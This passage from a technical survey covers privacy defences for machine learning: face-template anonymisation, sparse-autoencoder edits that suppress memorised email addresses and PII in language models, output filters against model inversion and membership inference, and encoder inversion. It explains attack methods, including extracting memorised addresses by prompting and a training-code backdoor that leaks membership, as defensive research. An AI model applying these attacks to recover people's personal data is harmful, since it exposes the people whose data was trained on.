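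Training against a classifier can destroy the differences between people before the map learns anything useful. TEMPER therefore initialises the map with the principal components, the directions in which the training embeddings vary most. The first 42 alone already give a template that works well for recognising people.

The entropy term has a trivial solution, which is to give everyone the same template. The relational term $L_{\text{rel}}$ prevents this by comparing pairs of photos of the same person:

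$$L_{\text{rel}}=\operatorname{mean}\big(r_i\cdot r_j-x_i\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

If all templates were identical, $r_i\cdot r_j$ would be 1 for every pair. The original similarities are usually lower, so the loss would be positive. The term excludes pairs of different people, so the map can change which people resemble each other, the pattern that Osorio-Roig and colleagues exploit.

The map could also mislead the classifier by squeezing all templates into a small region without removing the attribute, and an attacker could undo this by rescaling them. TEMPER therefore rescales each entry to the same mean and spread before classification. The map could also evade the classifier by moving the attribute into directions that the classifier no longer uses. To address this, the memory holds the templates of the last 256 batches, and the classifier trains on one of these old batches together with the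 current one.

As in ObscureNet, the decoder receives the attribute separately, here through the attribute code, so the template needs less of it. The VAE penalty keeps identity out of this second code by pulling each person's code towards a learned average for their group. Öztürk and colleagues derive a bound on the information that the attribute code $z_{\text{att}}$ can hold about the embedding:

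$$I(x,z_{\text{att}})\le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{att}}]+\log(\text{number of groups})$$

For gender with a 42-entry template, the penalty ended at about 0.04 bits, which limits the code to about 1.04 bits. That is enough to record gender but almost nothing else, whereas PFRNet's attribute code also contained a good deal of information about identity.

In one variant, Öztürk and colleagues applied the entropy term to the VAE's noisy code instead of the stored template. Shrinking the mean makes the noise relatively larger, so the noisy code becomes less informative, but the stored template is the mean scaled to length 1 and does not change. This variant leaked at least 60% at every privacy weight, even when its auxiliary classifier was at chance.

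### How much the autoencoder contributes

Öztürk and colleagues removed parts of TEMPER to find out which ones matter. The table shows their results for gender with 42 entries and $\lambda=30$. The true match rate is measured at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and leakage is again measured as balanced accuracy.

| Version | True match rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 97.6% | 96.0% |
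| First 42 principal components, no further training | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| TEMPER | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| without the VAE | 81.1% | 52.6% |
| without the VAE and memory | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| without the VAE, memory and relational term | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| without the memory and relational term | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| TEMPER from a random start | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| from a random start, without the memory and relational term | 1.7% | 71.8% |

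Removing the VAE, including the decoder and the attribute code, changed very little. Leakage rose by less than one point, from 51.7% to 52.6%. The increase is probably real, since the version with the VAE leaked less in all three pairs of training runs. For ethnicity, three runs with and without the VAE showed no clear difference in leakage, and the VAE raised the true match rate by less than one point.

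The VAE was more useful without the relational term. In a model with neither the memory nor the relational term, adding the VAE raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 77.4% and lowered leakage from 53.6% to 51.2%. Reconstruction preserves some of the information that distinguishes people, but the relational term does so more directly, so the VAE adds little when both are used.

Most of the protection comes from shortening the template. Keeping 42 principal components, without using any gender labels, removed about 25 of the 46 points by which the original leakage exceeded chance. Training against the classifier removed most of the rest. At the lower privacy weight $\lambda=3$, TEMPER reduced leakage from 70.7% to 54.5% and kept the true match rate at 92.1%, so this training reduced accuracy no further than shortening the template already had. Removing the VAE at this weight left leakage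 at 54.5% and the true match rate at 92.0%.

A linear autoencoder trained to minimise squared error keeps the same directions as the principal components, so its bottleneck would discard the same information as TEMPER's shorter template does. But this protection comes from the limited size of the code, and TEMPER obtains it by calculating the components directly. It doesn't use the decoder or attribute code to produce the stored templates. The operator needs only the linear map, which has 21,546 parameters for a 42-entry template, and the scaling to length 1.

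The starting point matters mainly when the privacy weight is high. From a random start, TEMPER's leakage was 54.6% at $\lambda=3$, about the same as from the principal components, but putting more weight on privacy increased it to 65.8% at $\lambda=30$. At that weight, the linear attacker performed at chance (49.5%), but a neural network still recovered gender information.

The VAE and the simulated attacker did little to reduce gender leakage when the template was too long. With a 256-entry template, the complete system's gender leakage was at least 95.5% at every privacy weight tested, almost as high as that of the original embeddings.

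## Editing a language model's activations with sparse autoencoders

Defences for face templates and motion data protect people whose data a trained model processes. A language model can also reveal personally identifiable information (PII) from its training text. If that text contained someone's email address, the model may have memorised it and may correctly complete the prompt "The email address of [name] is". The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts, and doesn't need codes, auxiliary data or a classifier.

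Differential privacy suits this problem better than attribute inference, because the people at risk are in the training data. However, it can make the model much worse. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy to train six small language models on court cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to between 1.5 and 7.9 times its original level.

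Later training can make a model reproduce memorised addresses that it does not reproduce today, so checking its current output is not enough. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that this happens mostly to addresses that share sequences of characters or words with the new training text. Editing a trained model's activations requires no retraining and could, in principle, block every memorised address at once.

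### A wide code with few active entries

For every token, which is a word or part of a word, each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers called activations. Single entries of this vector are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

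$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Each direction $f_j$ represents one concept, and $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in the activation vector $x$. The model can represent this many concepts because most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given token.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions, using one entry of its wide code for each. In the k-sparse version, the number of active entries is fixed:

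$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned vector $b$ from the activations and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. An entry together with its decoder column is called a feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, and a small extra term trains unused features on the remaining error so that they don't stay unused.

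Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept, because the autoencoder has to describe each token with only a few features. If certain features stood for email addresses, an operator could set them to zero and leave everything else alone. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that zeroing a feature is the same as subtracting its decoder column, multiplied by its current value, from the activations.

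Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B that a language model labelled "references to personally identifiable information and its collection". Liu and Deng stress that knowing what activates a feature does not show how it affects the model's output. A feature that responds to discussions of personal data, for example, may not help the model recall anyone's address.

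Some features do have specific effects. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find features tied to a coherent group of words. These made up about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, zeroing one of these features changed the score of its associated word more than zeroing a comparable feature did.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When all directions were equally common, the k-sparse kind recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real models, it recovered 43%, and the other three kinds recovered only 7% to 9%.

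Autoencoders trained on real activations, but with every decoder column kept close to a random starting direction, scored 0.73 on a test of editing single facts, such as which country a city is in. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72, and those with completely random decoder columns still scored about 0.6. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

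### How PrivacyScalpel finds and edits features

Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, used a k-sparse autoencoder to stop language models from revealing email addresses. They fine-tuned two models, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b, on the Enron corpus, a collection of real emails from an American company. The method then has four steps:

1. Train a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell passages that contain an email address from passages that do not, and choose the layer where it is most accurate.
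2. Train a k-sparse autoencoder on that layer's activations, using general text.
3. Run Enron passages with email addresses through the autoencoder, and rank the features by how strongly they are active from the start of the address.
4. Whenever the model is about to generate a token, encode the activations of the latest token, edit the code, and pass the decoded result to the next layer.

In Gemma2-2b, the classifier was most accurate at layer 9 (94.7%), and its lowest accuracy at any layer was 91.5%. The autoencoder for layer 9 has 65,536 features, of which up to 512 can be active at once, while the original activation vector has 2,304 entries.

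PrivacyScalpel's simplest edit sets the highest-ranked features to zero. The ranking does not account for how active these features are on ordinary text, so it may include features that have little to do with email addresses. The edit is also broad. Zeroing the top 1,000 features, when only 512 can be active at once, could remove much of the autoencoder's code whenever the model is writing an address.

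The other kind of edit, called steering, shifts the code along a vector $v$:

$$z'=z+\alpha v$$

The vector $v$ points from text without email addresses towards text with them, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes the code away from addresses. Frikha and colleagues computed $v$ in three ways: as the weights of a classifier trained on all features, as the weights of one trained only on the top-ranked features, and as the difference between the average codes of the two kinds of text. The edit changes only features that are already active, which keeps the code sparse.

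### Email leakage before and after editing

Frikha and colleagues measured leakage by combining 3,300 names with four ways of asking for an address and counting how often the model gave the correct one. Gemma2-2b did so for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or about 680. They measured utility as average accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. They also applied the same kinds of edit directly to the activation vector, without an autoencoder. Each cell of the table lists leakage first, then accuracy.

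| Model | Edit | With autoencoder | Without autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b | none | 5.15%, 58.52% | 5.15%, 58.77% |
| Gemma2-2b | zero 1,000 entries | 0.03%, 58.25% | 2.83%, 58.07% |
| Gemma2-2b | zero 2,000 entries | 0.01%, 58.05% | 0.01%, 55.40% |
| Gemma2-2b | steer, top-ranked entries, $\alpha=-300$ | 0.0%, 58.19% | 0.03%, 58.07% |
| Gemma2-2b | steer, difference in averages, $\alpha=-200$ | 0.0%, 56.60% | 0.0%, 57.25% |
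| Llama2-7b | none | 2.92%, 65.77% | 3.11%, 65.35% |
| Llama2-7b | zero 2,000 entries | 0.0%, 64.60% | 0.05%, 63.48% |
| Llama2-7b | steer, all entries, $\alpha=-20$ | 0.0%, 65.29% | 0.0%, 63.88% |

Steering the top-ranked features gave the best result for Gemma2-2b, cutting leakage from 5.15% to 0.0%. Accuracy fell from 58.52% with the unedited autoencoder in place to 58.19%, so the model kept 99.4% of its utility. Compared with the original model, it kept 99.0%.

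Most of the improvement did not depend on the autoencoder. Applied directly to the activations, the same kind of steering left only about four successful prompts out of 13,200, and accuracy was 0.12 points lower. The autoencoder was more useful for Llama2-7b. Steering on all entries eliminated leakage with or without it, but accuracy was 1.4 points higher with it. Steering Gemma2-2b along the difference in averages worked slightly better without the autoencoder.

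The autoencoder's advantage looks largest when the edit sets entries to zero, but those comparisons are uneven. Zeroing 2,000 entries affects 3% of the code's features but deletes 87% of the activation vector. Even that deletion lowered accuracy on the questions by only 3.4 points, possibly because the edit changes only the latest token and later layers can still use information from earlier ones. High accuracy on the questions is therefore limited evidence that an edit was precise.

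The questions also do not require the model to write email addresses, so an edit that left it unable to write any address would reduce leakage to zero and might not affect accuracy. Frikha and colleagues did not test this, and they did not compare their chosen features with random ones. Untargeted changes may also reduce leakage, since inserting an autoencoder at layer 20 without editing any features lowered it from 5.15% to 3.27%. They conclude that email features are less prominent at that depth, but reconstruction errors could have had the same effect.

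Even a precise edit would leave the addresses memorised in the model's weights. The edit can protect against people who query a hosted model, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the autoencoder.

### Testing features against random directions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether editing a selected feature suppresses personal data better than a random change of the same size. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then trained k-sparse autoencoders at three layers in each model, giving 36 combinations of model, layer and data type.

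For each combination, they took features that were strongly active near the data and chose the one whose edit most reduced the probability of the correct data in ten records. They then tested it on 50 other records, with nine prompt formats. The edit changes the activation vector $h$ directly:

$$h'=h+\alpha\, z_f\, w_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's value and $w_f$ is its decoder column. With $\alpha=-1$ the edit would remove the feature's contribution. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=-2$, which reverses it. For the control, they replaced the feature's direction with a random direction $r$ of length 1 and kept the size of the change the same:

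$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert z_f\, w_f\rVert\, r$$

Their main measure was log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct data, averaged over tokens. It can register small changes even if the model never outputs the data. But it can also fall while the correct token remains the model's first choice, so they added a measure based on rank, $\sum_t \log_2(\text{rank}_t)$. A token that is the model's first choice adds 0 to this sum, and a token in eighth place adds 3. An edit passed if it met three conditions:

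- The log-probability fell by at least 0.3, which with natural logarithms means that a typical token became about a quarter less likely.
- The rank measure rose by at least 1.
- On both measures, the effect was at least five times as large as that of the random direction.

Seventeen of the 36 edits looked successful by log-probability alone, but only one met all three conditions. Of the other 16, 13 also met the rank condition and failed only because random directions had comparable or larger effects. In eight of the 17, the random direction lowered the log-probability more than the feature did. This is especially damaging because Lee and colleagues had selected each feature for its effect on log-probability, which should have given it an advantage over a random direction.

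A random direction could be unusually disruptive because it moves the activations away from any pattern the model normally produces. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test for patients' names in four cases, using the decoder columns of 20 other features from the same autoencoder. The table shows the change in log-probability, where a more negative number means stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Selected feature | Random direction | Other features, average | Other features with a stronger effect |
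|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

Gemma's layer 20 is the clearest example of the failure that Lee and colleagues call random-dominant. The random direction suppressed names more than the selected feature did in all 50 records. The selected edit also reduced Gemma's accuracy on three sets of medical and general questions by 14 to 26 points, and the edit to Qwen's layer 18 reduced accuracy by 12 to 33.5 points. Changes this large disrupt the model in general, which also lowers the probability of the correct name.

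Lee and colleagues call the other failure "feature selection collapse". In three of the nine layers, their procedure chose the same feature for names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. In Llama's layer 8, the feature was almost equally active for all four, but editing it affected names 2.3 times as much as the other types on average. A shared feature might be convenient for someone who wants to hide all personal data. However, most of the other features tested in place of this one suppressed names more, which is stronger evidence against it.

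Only the edit for names in Llama's layer 16 succeeded. Its effect was nearly 2,000 times that of the random direction, and it remained strong in all nine prompt formats, including Korean text and JSON. Accuracy on the three sets of questions did not fall. The test can therefore detect a specific effect when one exists.

### Tracing whether a feature carries personal data

In their main test, Lee and colleagues used log-probability both to choose the features and to evaluate them. To avoid this circularity, they ran a second test on the five features that were most often active immediately before the data. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system.

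The test uses pairs of texts. One text, $x_1$, contains the original data $y$, such as a phone number, and the other, $x_0$, contains a substitute. Writing $\mathrm{lp}(y\mid x)$ for the log-probability of the original data given a text, the two quantities of interest are

$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathrm{lp}(y\mid x_1)-\mathrm{lp}(y\mid x_0)$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}_f=\mathrm{lp}(y\mid x_1,\,f=0)-\mathrm{lp}(y\mid x_0)$$

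The total effect, TE, is how much more probable the original data are in the original text than in the altered text. $\mathrm{NIE}_f$ is the difference that remains after zeroing feature $f$. It is zero if the whole effect passes through the feature, and equal to TE if none of it does.

Lee and colleagues tested 180 features on 50 pairs each, which took 9,000 runs, and analysed the 150 whose total effect was not negligible. They counted a feature as indistinguishable from random if its $\mathrm{NIE}_f$ was between half and twice the value for a random direction of the same size. By this standard, 146 of the 150 (97.3%) were indistinguishable from random. The four exceptions all came from the tests on names in Gemma.

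The 97.3% figure overstates how similar the features were to random directions. If the random direction has almost no influence, a feature must account for more than half of the total effect to count as different, so a feature responsible for 40% would fail this test even though it would be useful in a defence. However, the averages suggest that most features accounted for far less than 40%. For Gemma's email addresses, the total effect was 2.58, and zeroing a feature still left 2.50 on average.

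Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways of finding the parts of a model that cause a leak. They propose tracing circuits, the connections inside a model that together produce a behaviour. Hughes and colleagues took this approach in PATCH, which does not use an autoencoder. They identified the connections that mattered most for predicting names, locations and race, and disabled those that all three shared. They then sampled text from the models and measured the share of the training set's personal data that appeared in it. For GPT2-Medium, this share fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose only from about 9 to 10.

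A feature that does not cause a leak can still help to detect personal data, because detection requires only a correlation. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a shopping and services company. Its F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same language model. It also generalised better from synthetic training examples to real messages than classifiers on raw activations did, though a smaller model fine-tuned for the task did equally well or better. Rakuten has deployed the system.

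### Why the two results do not settle the question

Lee and colleagues show that a drop in log-probability is not enough to establish that an edit targets personal data. They describe earlier work, including PrivacyScalpel, as relying mainly on log-probability, but PrivacyScalpel's main measure was whether the model produced the right address, so their finding does not refute it. Their criticism that PrivacyScalpel had no random control still applies, whatever the measure.

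Another difference is that PrivacyScalpel replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, while Lee and colleagues change the original activations and so avoid the reconstruction error. The number of features edited probably matters more. Lee and colleagues edited one feature at a time, whereas PrivacyScalpel had to set about 1,000 to zero to nearly eliminate leakage. A memorised address could depend on many features that each have little effect alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that editing several features together might still work.

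The most important difference is that the records Lee and colleagues used for testing share no names, numbers or addresses with the notes on which they fine-tuned the models, so the models could not have memorised the records from those notes. Lee and colleagues treat a large total effect as a sign of memorisation, and email addresses showed one in all three models. But the addresses were built from the patients' names, so a model given the name could partly predict the address. Even the successful edit in Llama's layer 16 lowered the probability of names absent from the fine-tuning notes, so it may have weakened the model's general tendency to write names.

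PrivacyScalpel has the advantage of using real emails and testing extraction directly. It also kept accuracy almost unchanged, unlike the two nonselective edits whose accuracy Lee and colleagues measured, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for its results. But removing memorised addresses and making the model worse at writing any address would explain those results equally well.

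An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating PrivacyScalpel on the same Enron models and prompts, with full encoding and decoding, and adding two controls. One would zero the same number of randomly chosen features that are equally active at the same tokens. The other would shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If either control reduced leakage as much as PrivacyScalpel did, at the same accuracy, choosing features for their link to email addresses would add no benefit.

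If the edit worked only with the selected features, researchers could then give the model a new email address in the prompt and ask it to repeat the address later. If the model could repeat the new address but no longer produced memorised ones, it would have lost access specifically to the memorised addresses. If it could produce neither, the edit would have suppressed email addresses in general. That might be an acceptable defence for a chatbot that never needs to write one, but not for an assistant that handles correspondence.

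## Filtering a model's outputs with an autoencoder

A classifier usually gives each possible class a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The scores are a useful measure of confidence in that label, but they can also reveal information about the input. An output filter changes the scores before they leave the service, and the classifier doesn't have to be retrained.

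### What confidence scores reveal

An attacker can also use the basic attack on codes against confidence scores, either to infer an attribute such as race or to rebuild the photo (model inversion). Membership inference works because classifiers tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones.

The number of classes limits how much the scores can reveal. A two-class classifier returns only one independent number, because the second score is one minus the first. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) found that this number contains little extra information if the classifier is an ordinary one. An attacker using only the score from a smile detector inferred gender with 68.2% accuracy, while the more common gender made up about 67% of the training photos. Scores for more classes revealed somewhat more. When a classifier sorted people into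 two age groups, an attacker could tell white from non-white people with 62% accuracy. With five age groups, accuracy was 67%, compared with 58% for guessing.

A dishonest provider can make the scores reveal far more. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a smile detector to be less certain about men than about women. Scores of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.25) give the same label, but the second pair also indicates a man. The detector's accuracy fell only from 92.15% to 91.65%, while the accuracy of gender inference rose to 94.2%.

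### Prediction purification

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, place a small autoencoder after the classifier. They train it on scores for reference data that the classifier never saw. If $F$ is the classifier and $G$ the autoencoder, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert G(F(x))-F(x)\rVert+\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(G(F(x)),\,l\big)\Big],\qquad l=\arg\max F(x)$$

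The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a cross-entropy that keeps the classifier's predicted label $l$, even if it is wrong. For a ten-class problem, the autoencoder's layers have 10, 7, 4, 7 and 10 units. The narrow middle layer makes it learn the common patterns in the scores and lose much of the detail of individual vectors. In use, the autoencoder rebuilds every vector from these patterns, so scores for training examples should resemble scores for unseen ones.

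Suppose a classifier labels faces as smiling, neutral or frowning, in that order. With invented numbers, the filter might work like this:

| Photo | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.86, 0.09, 0.05) |
| Not in the training set | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.84, 0.11, 0.05) |

Both photos keep the label "smiling", but the difference between their top scores shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02. The autoencoder trains only on vectors of the second kind. For this vector, the reconstruction term is $\sqrt{0.04^2+0.04^2}\approx 0.057$ and the label term is $-\ln 0.84\approx 0.174$. The label term is lowest when the predicted class has a score of 1, so a very large $\lambda$ would push the filter towards returning little more than the label.

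Yang and colleagues also tried training the autoencoder against two other networks. One is a simulated attacker that tries to rebuild the input from the purified scores. The other tries to distinguish purified scores from original scores for unseen data, and the autoencoder learns to make this difficult.

### What Purifier adds

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, redesigned the filter to remove three differences between scores for training examples and scores for unseen data.

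The first is the shape of individual vectors, such as the very high top score in the example. Purifier again trains on scores for unseen data, but it uses a conditional VAE that also receives the predicted label, so it can learn a separate pattern for each class.

Second, scores for training examples with the same label cluster more tightly than scores for unseen examples, so Purifier adds random noise to the autoencoder's code to scatter them. The 2020 filter instead aimed to make all the scores cluster tightly. It is unclear how much the noise contributes, because the published loss has no VAE penalty to keep the codes close together.

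The third is the label itself, which is correct more often for training examples. A component called the label swapper picks a fixed, random share of the training examples and returns their second most likely class instead. The share is

$$p_{\text{swap}}=\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{\text{training accuracy}}$$

For a face classifier with 100% accuracy on its training photos and 77.68% on new ones, this is about 22%. The swapper stores the original scores of the chosen examples and checks each query for a close match. People whose photos are among those examples get a wrong answer by design, and accuracy on unseen data does not measure these errors.

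### Attribute inference and reconstruction

Yang and colleagues tested Purifier against attribute inference on a gender classifier for UTKFace photos. The attacker tried to infer race, which the dataset records in five groups. Purifier lowered the attacker's accuracy from 31.06% to 20.94%, close to the 20% expected from picking a group at random. The classifier's accuracy on unseen photos fell only from 83.08% to 82.78%.

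However, always guessing the most common group in UTKFace would be right about 42% of the time. Unless the test used equal numbers from each group, the attack was less accurate than this even without a defence, so its further decline is little evidence of privacy. Malekzadeh and colleagues also found that an ordinary gender classifier's scores could not distinguish white from non-white people in the same dataset better than chance, so the undefended outputs may have revealed little about race. In a later journal version, *Defending Data Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models by Mitigating Prediction Distinguishability*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that an enhanced attribute attack became completely ineffective.

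None of this shows that purification would stop a classifier designed to leak. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the classifier's scores on unseen photos, so it could also reproduce the hidden signal.

The reconstruction results look stronger. The classifier recognises 530 people from FaceScrub, so an attacker receives 530 scores for each photo. The attacker trained a decoder on CelebA photos, and the table shows the decoder's mean squared error on FaceScrub. Higher values mean worse reconstructions.

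| Output the attacker receives | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.0114 |
| Scores after the 2020 autoencoder alone | 0.0443 |
| Scores after the 2020 autoencoder trained against both networks | 0.0448 |
| Scores after Purifier | 0.0454 |
| Predicted label only | 0.0420 |

The plain autoencoder, trained without even the label term, accounts for nearly all of the increase. But the table suggests that the attacks on purified scores were too weak. The 2020 filter keeps almost every label, so an attacker could read the label from the purified scores and use the decoder trained on labels, with an error of about 0.042. The filter therefore can't hold an attacker's error above that level, and the decoders with higher errors missed information available to them.

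The benefit is also smaller when measured by how recognisable the faces are. Microsoft's face recognition service gave the reconstructions an average similarity to the original faces of 0.14 with Purifier and 0.17 with MemGuard, an earlier defence that adds noise to the scores to fool membership attacks. MemGuard barely changed the squared error, which was 0.0117, so the two defences differed nearly fourfold in error but only slightly in similarity.

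Such results can depend heavily on the attacker's decoder, as a newer output filter shows. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) use their own decoder to compute tiny changes to the scores. These changes disrupt the training of an attacker's decoder without changing any label. In a test with 100 people from FaceScrub, the classifier recognised the right person in 32.32% of reconstructions without the defence and 5.08% with it. The second figure rose to 20.46% when the attacker's decoder had six blocks of layers instead of the five assumed in the defence.

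### Membership inference

Purifier's main purpose is to prevent membership inference, and for this Yang and colleagues did test attackers who train on purified scores. One attacker knows half of the training set and trains on the defended classifier's scores for these examples and for known non-members. Another knows how the defence works, builds copies of the classifier and Purifier, and trains on their output. The table shows the attackers' accuracy without and with Purifier, where guessing would give 50%.

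| Data | Classifier on unseen data | Attacker who knows half the training set | Attacker who copies the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 classes) | 95.92% → 95.92% | 56.03% → 51.65% | 56.26% → 50.23% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records, 100 classes) | 84.36% → 83.23% | 70.36% → 51.71% | 64.43% → 50.13% |
| FaceScrub (530 people) | 77.68% → 77.52% | 69.34% → 51.56% | 75.04% → 50.00% |

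On three further datasets, Purifier lowered the first attacker's accuracy from between 66% and 82% to between 50% and 52%.

The 2020 filter had been less successful. Even against its most complete form, the first attacker reached 58% accuracy on FaceScrub, and 63% after Yang and colleagues increased the attacker's share of the training set to 80%. An attacker who knew the defence could also do better by copying it. Against a version trained only with the simulated reconstruction attacker, this raised the second attacker's accuracy on Purchase100 from 52.5% to 56.8%.

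Both filters require suitable reference data. When Yang and colleagues trained Purifier for the face classifier on scores for CIFAR-10 pictures, which show animals and vehicles, face recognition accuracy fell to 40%. Purifier also takes about 18 times as long to answer as the classifier alone, probably because it searches for matching scores.

### Attacks that use only the label

An attacker can ignore the scores and guess that an example was in the training set whenever the predicted label is correct. This guess is right for a share of members equal to the training accuracy, and for a share of non-members equal to one minus the test accuracy. With equal numbers of each, the attacker's accuracy is

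$$\frac{\text{training accuracy}+(1-\text{test accuracy})}{2}=0.5+\frac{g}{2}$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two accuracies. For the undefended FaceScrub classifier, this gives about 61%. The 2020 filter could not reduce it because it kept the labels.

Purifier's label swapper lowers this attack's accuracy to 50% by making $g$ almost zero. Its variational autoencoder alone gives hardly any protection. Another label-only attack on CIFAR-100 had an AUC of 0.667 without a defence, 0.663 with the autoencoder alone and 0.498 with the swapper added.

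More elaborate attacks still work to some extent. One measures how much an attacker must alter a photo before the model changes its label, since training photos usually need larger alterations. Purifier lowered this attack's AUC on FaceScrub from 0.774 to 0.619, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The swapper could expose some of the people it is meant to protect. Yang and colleagues report that it accurately recognises altered training photos when no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than $10^{-10}$. The smallest step in an ordinary digital photo is about 0.004. An attacker could therefore submit a photo, alter it slightly and submit it again. If the swapper then finds no match, the label returns to the classifier's original answer. A slight alteration would rarely change the label of a photo outside the training set, so a change would suggest that the person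 was in the set.

All these defences assume that the attacker sees only the output. An attacker who obtains the classifier can run it without the filter, and one who intercepts its internal features can use those instead, which often makes reconstruction easier.

### Stricter tests since Purifier

Purifier's membership results are averages over many examples, and an average near 50% can hide a serious leak for a few people. Newer tests therefore measure how many members an attack can identify while misclassifying very few non-members. LiRA, a leading attack evaluated this way, trains many models, some with a particular record and some without it, then checks which group the target model's score for that record resembles more.

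SELENA, a defence that Yang and colleagues compared with Purifier, illustrates the difference. It trains a classifier to imitate predictions from models that were not trained on the example being classified. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, two membership attacks against SELENA were right only 50.3% and 50.4% of the time. *MIST* (2023) tested SELENA on the same data, with a different classifier, and allowed attacks to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand. The LiRA attack flagged members 21 times as often as non-members, so it identified about 2% of them. If it guessed at random on the rest, its average accuracy would be about 50.5%. Attack accuracies of 50% to 52% against Purifier therefore do not rule out confident identification of a small group. Yang and colleagues discuss the stricter standard in the 2024 version of their paper.

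Some newer defences change how the classifier learns. *MIST* does this instead of filtering the output, while *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) trains the classifier to be less confident and also modifies its output scores so that they all show low confidence. Filtering is a poor safeguard if an attacker can interfere with training. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024), the attacker supplies training code that secretly makes the finished classifier reveal which records it was trained on, and the attack remained highly successful against two defences that obscure the output.

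## Reconstructing the original data from a code

An attacker who rebuilds a recognisable face from an image's code can judge the person's gender and approximate age, and perhaps identify them, without training a separate classifier for each task.

### Two ways to invert an encoder

The most common attack follows the basic attack on codes, but uses photos in place of attribute labels. The attacker runs public photos of faces through the encoder to collect pairs of photos and codes, then trains a decoder $D$ to turn each code $E(x)$ back into its photo $x$, usually by minimising the average squared difference between $D(E(x))$ and $x$. The attacker uses photos held back from training to test how well the decoder works on new people. Finally, the attacker applies the decoder to the victim's code $z^*$ to estimate the victim's photo.

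Singh, Chopra and colleagues, in *DISCO*, point out that the pairs can also come from another user of the service who cooperates with the attacker. They describe a different attack that needs no pairs but does need the encoder's weights. The attacker starts with an untrained network $G$ that generates an image, computes the image's code and adjusts the network to bring this code closer to the victim's:

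$$\min_{G}\;\lVert E(G)-z^*\rVert^2$$

Adjusting a network rather than individual pixels helps because convolutional networks produce natural-looking shapes more easily than random noise. Singh and colleagues consider this search harder to defend against because it requires no pairs. However, anyone with the weights can also make pairs from public photos, so a defence needs to withstand both attacks.

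### Why a short code is not enough

The length of a code is a poor guide to how well an attacker can invert it. Suppose each record gives a person's height in centimetres, inches and feet. A code with one entry is enough to recover all three, because an attacker who has the height in one unit can convert it to the others.

Faces are less predictable, but they also follow patterns. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, and a trained decoder has learned which ones look like faces, so the code only needs enough information to choose among plausible faces. In principle, singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, and two 32-bit numbers can hold 64 bits. Real encoders use their codes less efficiently than this, but the calculation shows that limiting a code to a few entries does not guarantee privacy.

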